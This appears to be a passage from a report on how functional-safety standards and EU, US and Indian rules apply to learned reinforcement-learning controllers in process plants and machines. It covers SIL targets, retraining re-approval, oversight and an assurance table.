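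The policy's record still matters, because a trip is only one of the safeguards between a failure and an accident. HSE treats a safety system as working in low-demand mode if the plant needs it no more than once a year. The 840-hour trial is consistent with up to 31 demands a year. Lowering that upper bound to one would take three years without a failure.

### How the standards treat ordinary control

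IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, applies the approach of the more general IEC 61508. Both separate safety functions from ordinary control. A policy that sets the tank's inlet valve to keep production steady belongs to ordinary control, even though its mistakes could cause an overflow.

According to HSE, a company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once in 11 years, unless it treats the controller as safety-related. In its functional safety podcast, the consultancy Kenexis calls the sentence that sets this limit probably the most argued-over in IEC 61511, and notes that it turns control loops with over-optimistic claims into SIL 1 controllers. A vendor who advertises a policy as failing less often than the limit is therefore promising to meet a standard that very few learned controllers could meet.

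If a conventional loop controls the tank and fails dangerously once in 11 years, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 88, which is within SIL 1. With the policy, the factor was 750, which is within SIL 2. That figure uses a pessimistic bound on the policy's failure rate, but even the rate that gives a 50 per cent chance of four years without a dangerous failure leads to a factor of 173, which is still SIL 2. The lower factor for the conventional loop is based on decades of industrial experience. Replacing that loop with a policy could therefore mean buying a SIL 2 trip instead of a SIL 1 trip.

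The standard also limits how much protection engineers may credit to the ordinary control system. Kenexis explains that they may credit a control-system layer with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10, that they may count no more than two control-system items in any one accident scenario, and that the items must be independent. A standby computer that takes over when the first one crashes does not count as a second layer.

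These rules apply to the previous section's filters and fallback controllers when they run in the ordinary control system, so five software checks in that system don't together count as a risk reduction factor of 100,000. In the tank example, the policy's failure is the first item and a filter could be the second. If the filter is independent enough to be credited with the full factor of 10, the trip has to supply only a factor of 75, and SIL 1 is sufficient again. If the filter shares the policy's computer or level gauge, it may get no credit.

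A plant can also claim little risk reduction from a person's approval. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails in 1 of 10 emergencies. It expects a plant that claims a lower rate to design the alarm and the operator's response as a safety system, independent of process control, with a written response to each alarm that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and reviewing a policy's proposals meets none of these expectations.

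Neither standard is a law, but regulators use both as benchmarks. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for inspectors of Britain's major-hazard sites, names IEC 61511 as an example of accepted good practice. A British plant operator who doesn't follow it should expect to justify the alternative.

Both standards predate the current interest in learned control. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511's main part, with a 2017 amendment. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, remains current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check safety work. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists revised guidance on "proven in use", the argument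 that a component is reliable because it has worked for a long time. However the guidance is worded, that argument would be hard to make for a policy that its owner retrains every year.

### AI in and around safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the main international document on AI and functional safety. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI that performs part of a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and AI that engineers use to help design a safety function.

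Most of the industrial cases so far, including Yokkaichi, are of the second kind, with a learned controller and conventional protection. If a learned filter were the only thing preventing an overflow, it would be performing a safety function, and its designers would face the 300,000-hour problem or need other convincing evidence that the network is reliable. An example of the third kind would be using a policy in a simulator to search for dangerous combinations of events, so that engineers can set the trip correctly.

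TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, according to the testing company Nemko. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have them. The German standards body DIN still lists part 1 as a project, and its entry, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for the same three uses. Part 3, which will give examples, was a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Until the series is final, a manufacturer who puts a neural network in a safety function has no settled international requirements to follow.

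The current international safety standard for robots is ISO 10218:2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete cell, including guards and the ways people can enter. The standard deals with protective functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force, which have to work whatever program is moving the arm. In the SHaRe-RL experiments, the 5-newton limit protected a connector. If the same limit were meant to protect someone's fingers, it would be a safety function, and the 0.3 seconds the force took to settle would matter much more.

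IEC 62061, whose latest edition (2.2) was published in March 2026, covers the safety-related control systems of machines (IEC, 2026). It includes requirements on the independence of the people who verify and validate software. The team that trained a policy and wants to see it running should not be the only one to decide whether it is ready.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, such as robot cells and compressors. It also covers the pumps connected to a distillation column, but not the column as a whole. The regulation excludes machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and electric motors that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules.

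The EU machinery regulation's strictest provisions on machine learning concern safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body, rather than the manufacturer, must assess these components, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. They could include a learned camera system that stops a robot when someone approaches. A learned policy that only moves the robot would not be covered if a conventional scanner protects the people nearby.

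It is unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving once its weights are fixed. The certification company Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation does not define the term, and argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on fixed weights to avoid the independent assessment.

The Machinery Regulation also sets rules for control systems more widely. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A robot that continues to learn on the factory floor therefore needs boundaries that training can't alter.

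The regulation also limits what a manufacturer can expect of the operator. Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and work rates set by the machine. A robot cell that was safe only if someone watched it continuously for eight hours would conflict with the first requirement, and one that demanded an approval every 30 seconds might conflict with the second. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why. Emergency stops may only back up other safeguards, so an operator ready to press one cannot replace a guard or an automatic force limit.

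### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. In industry, these are mainly safety components of products that already need independent safety assessment, or of infrastructure such as water, gas, heating and electricity supply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed and narrowed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses and from 2 August 2028 to products. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

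A policy that reduces the energy use of an office cooling plant should be exempt. The tank's policy is harder to classify because its purpose is steady production, but a wrong action could cause an overflow. If an independent trip would stop the overflow, the owner could argue that a failure of the policy alone endangers nobody. The amendments don't settle whether that argument works. If it does, companies will have a legal reason as well as a technical one to keep protection separate from the learned controller.

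For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that people can effectively oversee. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Oversight measures should suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The article does not require a person to approve each action of an industrial controller, so a supervised closed loop can comply. An unattended fast loop is a harder case because, although a person can stop the whole run, a fault that does harm within milliseconds requires an automatic safe stop.

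Article 14 will not apply directly to machinery, however. The 2026 amendments removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk regime and instructed the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards as evidence that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

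Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers in an uncertain position for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't brake, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, is less critical. It reports that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

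"Limbo" is partly an exaggeration, because the Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems apply from January 2027. Among other things, they require the safety-related decisions of self-evolving machines to be recorded and kept for a year. But the manufacturer keeps these records only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The forklift driver would still have no right to see them under that provision, so Ståhl and Romani's complaint holds on this point.

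Process plants benefit less from these changes than machine builders. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain under the AI Act's main regime, so a learned safety component in either could become high-risk in August 2028. An ordinary learned controller backed by a conventional safety system probably would not be classed as high-risk.

Every company that provides or uses AI, whatever the risk, must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, the law has stated that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of literacy.

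### The United States and India

The United States has no equivalent federal law on AI in machinery. For plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals, the main requirements come from the process safety management rule of OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. The rule requires a hazard analysis, which the plant must revalidate at least every five years, operator training with a refresher at least every three years, and a written procedure for managing changes to the process's technology, equipment or procedures. The rule does not mention reinforcement learning, but switching control of a valve from a PID loop to a learned policy would very likely count as a change of technology.

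American engineers largely rely on the same international approach to design safety systems. Before risk-based standards arrived, designers followed rules of thumb that worked quite well but not entirely satisfactorily, according to Kenexis' *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018). The guidance from CISA and its partners on keeping a human in the loop is voluntary.

The Bureau of Indian Standards had already adopted IEC 61511 when it published *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national document identical to TR 5469. Adopting TR 5469 gives Indian engineers an official reference for AI near safety functions, but it does not turn the technical report's advice into requirements.

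### Re-approval after retraining

A retrained policy is a new controller. Correcting its behaviour in one situation can change its behaviour in others, because it uses the same weights in all of them. BCOOLER's engineers retrained it every day, so each version had at most 24 hours of operating history. Without other evidence, 24 hours without a failure is compatible with an average of one failure every eight hours.

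The legal requirements are less strict than the statistical ones. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Most retraining would not count as one, particularly if the policy performs no safety function.

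The AI Act similarly lets the provider of a high-risk system describe planned changes in advance, so that a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for each one. Under the 2026 amendments, a company that puts a high-risk system into service before the rules apply has to comply only once it significantly changes the design. The amendments don't define when retraining counts as a significant change. Replacing a network's reward and inputs presumably would count, but another week of training on the same data presumably would not.

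Plants need a more practical test than this. They could run the old and new policies on the same plant records and compare the outputs. If the tank's new policy chooses a valve position within 2 percentage points of the old one in 99.6 per cent of 100,000 recorded states, engineers can concentrate on the other 400. If most of these come from start-ups, the new policy could run in advisory mode during start-ups and in closed loop the rest of the time. The comparison can't cover states missing from the records, so engineers should also repeat every simulator test on the new policy, including one for each fault in earlier versions.

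The length of the trial limits how often a plant can retrain its policy. At Yokkaichi, six months of advisory operation came before closed-loop control. If a plant required that for every version, a policy retrained monthly would never finish a trial. The plant can either retrain rarely or approve the retraining procedure instead of each version, with fixed limits, automatic tests and a quick way to return to the previous version. The second option relies much more on independent protection, because nobody will have studied the version that is running.

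### Assurance for each arrangement

In the table, R marks a requirement and G marks good practice. The requirements come from IEC 61511, the EU rules and OSHA's rule, and each binds only the plants and machines it covers. IEC 61511 becomes binding in practice through regulators, contracts or company policy. Requirements for machines depend on what the learned component does, so those listed in one column can also apply in others.

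| | Advisory mode | Supervised closed loop | Unattended fast loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | R: analyse the process. G: include an accepted bad proposal as a cause | R: include the policy as a cause, with no better than one dangerous failure in 11 years | R: the same; for machines, include how learned behaviour may evolve |
| Tests before use | G: simulator, plant records, deliberately wrong proposals | G: the same, then a period in advisory mode and practice takeovers | R: independent assessment of self-evolving safety components in machines. G: worst-case timing, short runs on real equipment |
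| Independent protection | R: whatever the hazard analysis shows is necessary | R: the same, allowing for the policy's possible failure rate | R: the same, fast enough to work without a person |
| Operator training | R: AI literacy (EU), process training (OSHA). G: practice in rejecting proposals | R: the same. G: regular manual control and drills | R: the same. G: practice in stopping runs and studying recordings |
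| Security | R: assess attacks on the safety system. G: give the policy no write access | R: the same. G: store limits where the policy's computer can't change them | R: the same; for machines, protect safety-critical software and log changes. G: no outside connection |
| Monitoring | G: log proposals, decisions and results | G: track takeovers, blocked actions and prediction errors | R: keep safety-decision data for a year (self-evolving machines). G: record every run |
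| Re-approval after retraining | R: review the change if it affects the process (OSHA). G: repeat the tests | R: the same. G: compare versions, and return to advisory mode after large changes | R: new assessment after a substantial modification (machines). G: repeat all tests, including timing |

The security requirement comes from a clause on deliberate attacks that was added to IEC 61511 in 2016, according to Kenexis. The clause covers the safety system, so an intruder could still do a lot of economic damage by changing only the policy's reward or training data, which the clause does not protect.

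Almost everything that tests the policy itself is marked G. A plant could meet the requirements with a mediocre policy and operators who accept whatever it proposes, as long as the trip works. That is defensible for preventing explosions, but it leaves product quality, wear and fuel consumption to the owner's standards. A buyer who is told by a vendor that a learned controller is compliant therefore learns something about the equipment around it, but very little about how well it controls the process.
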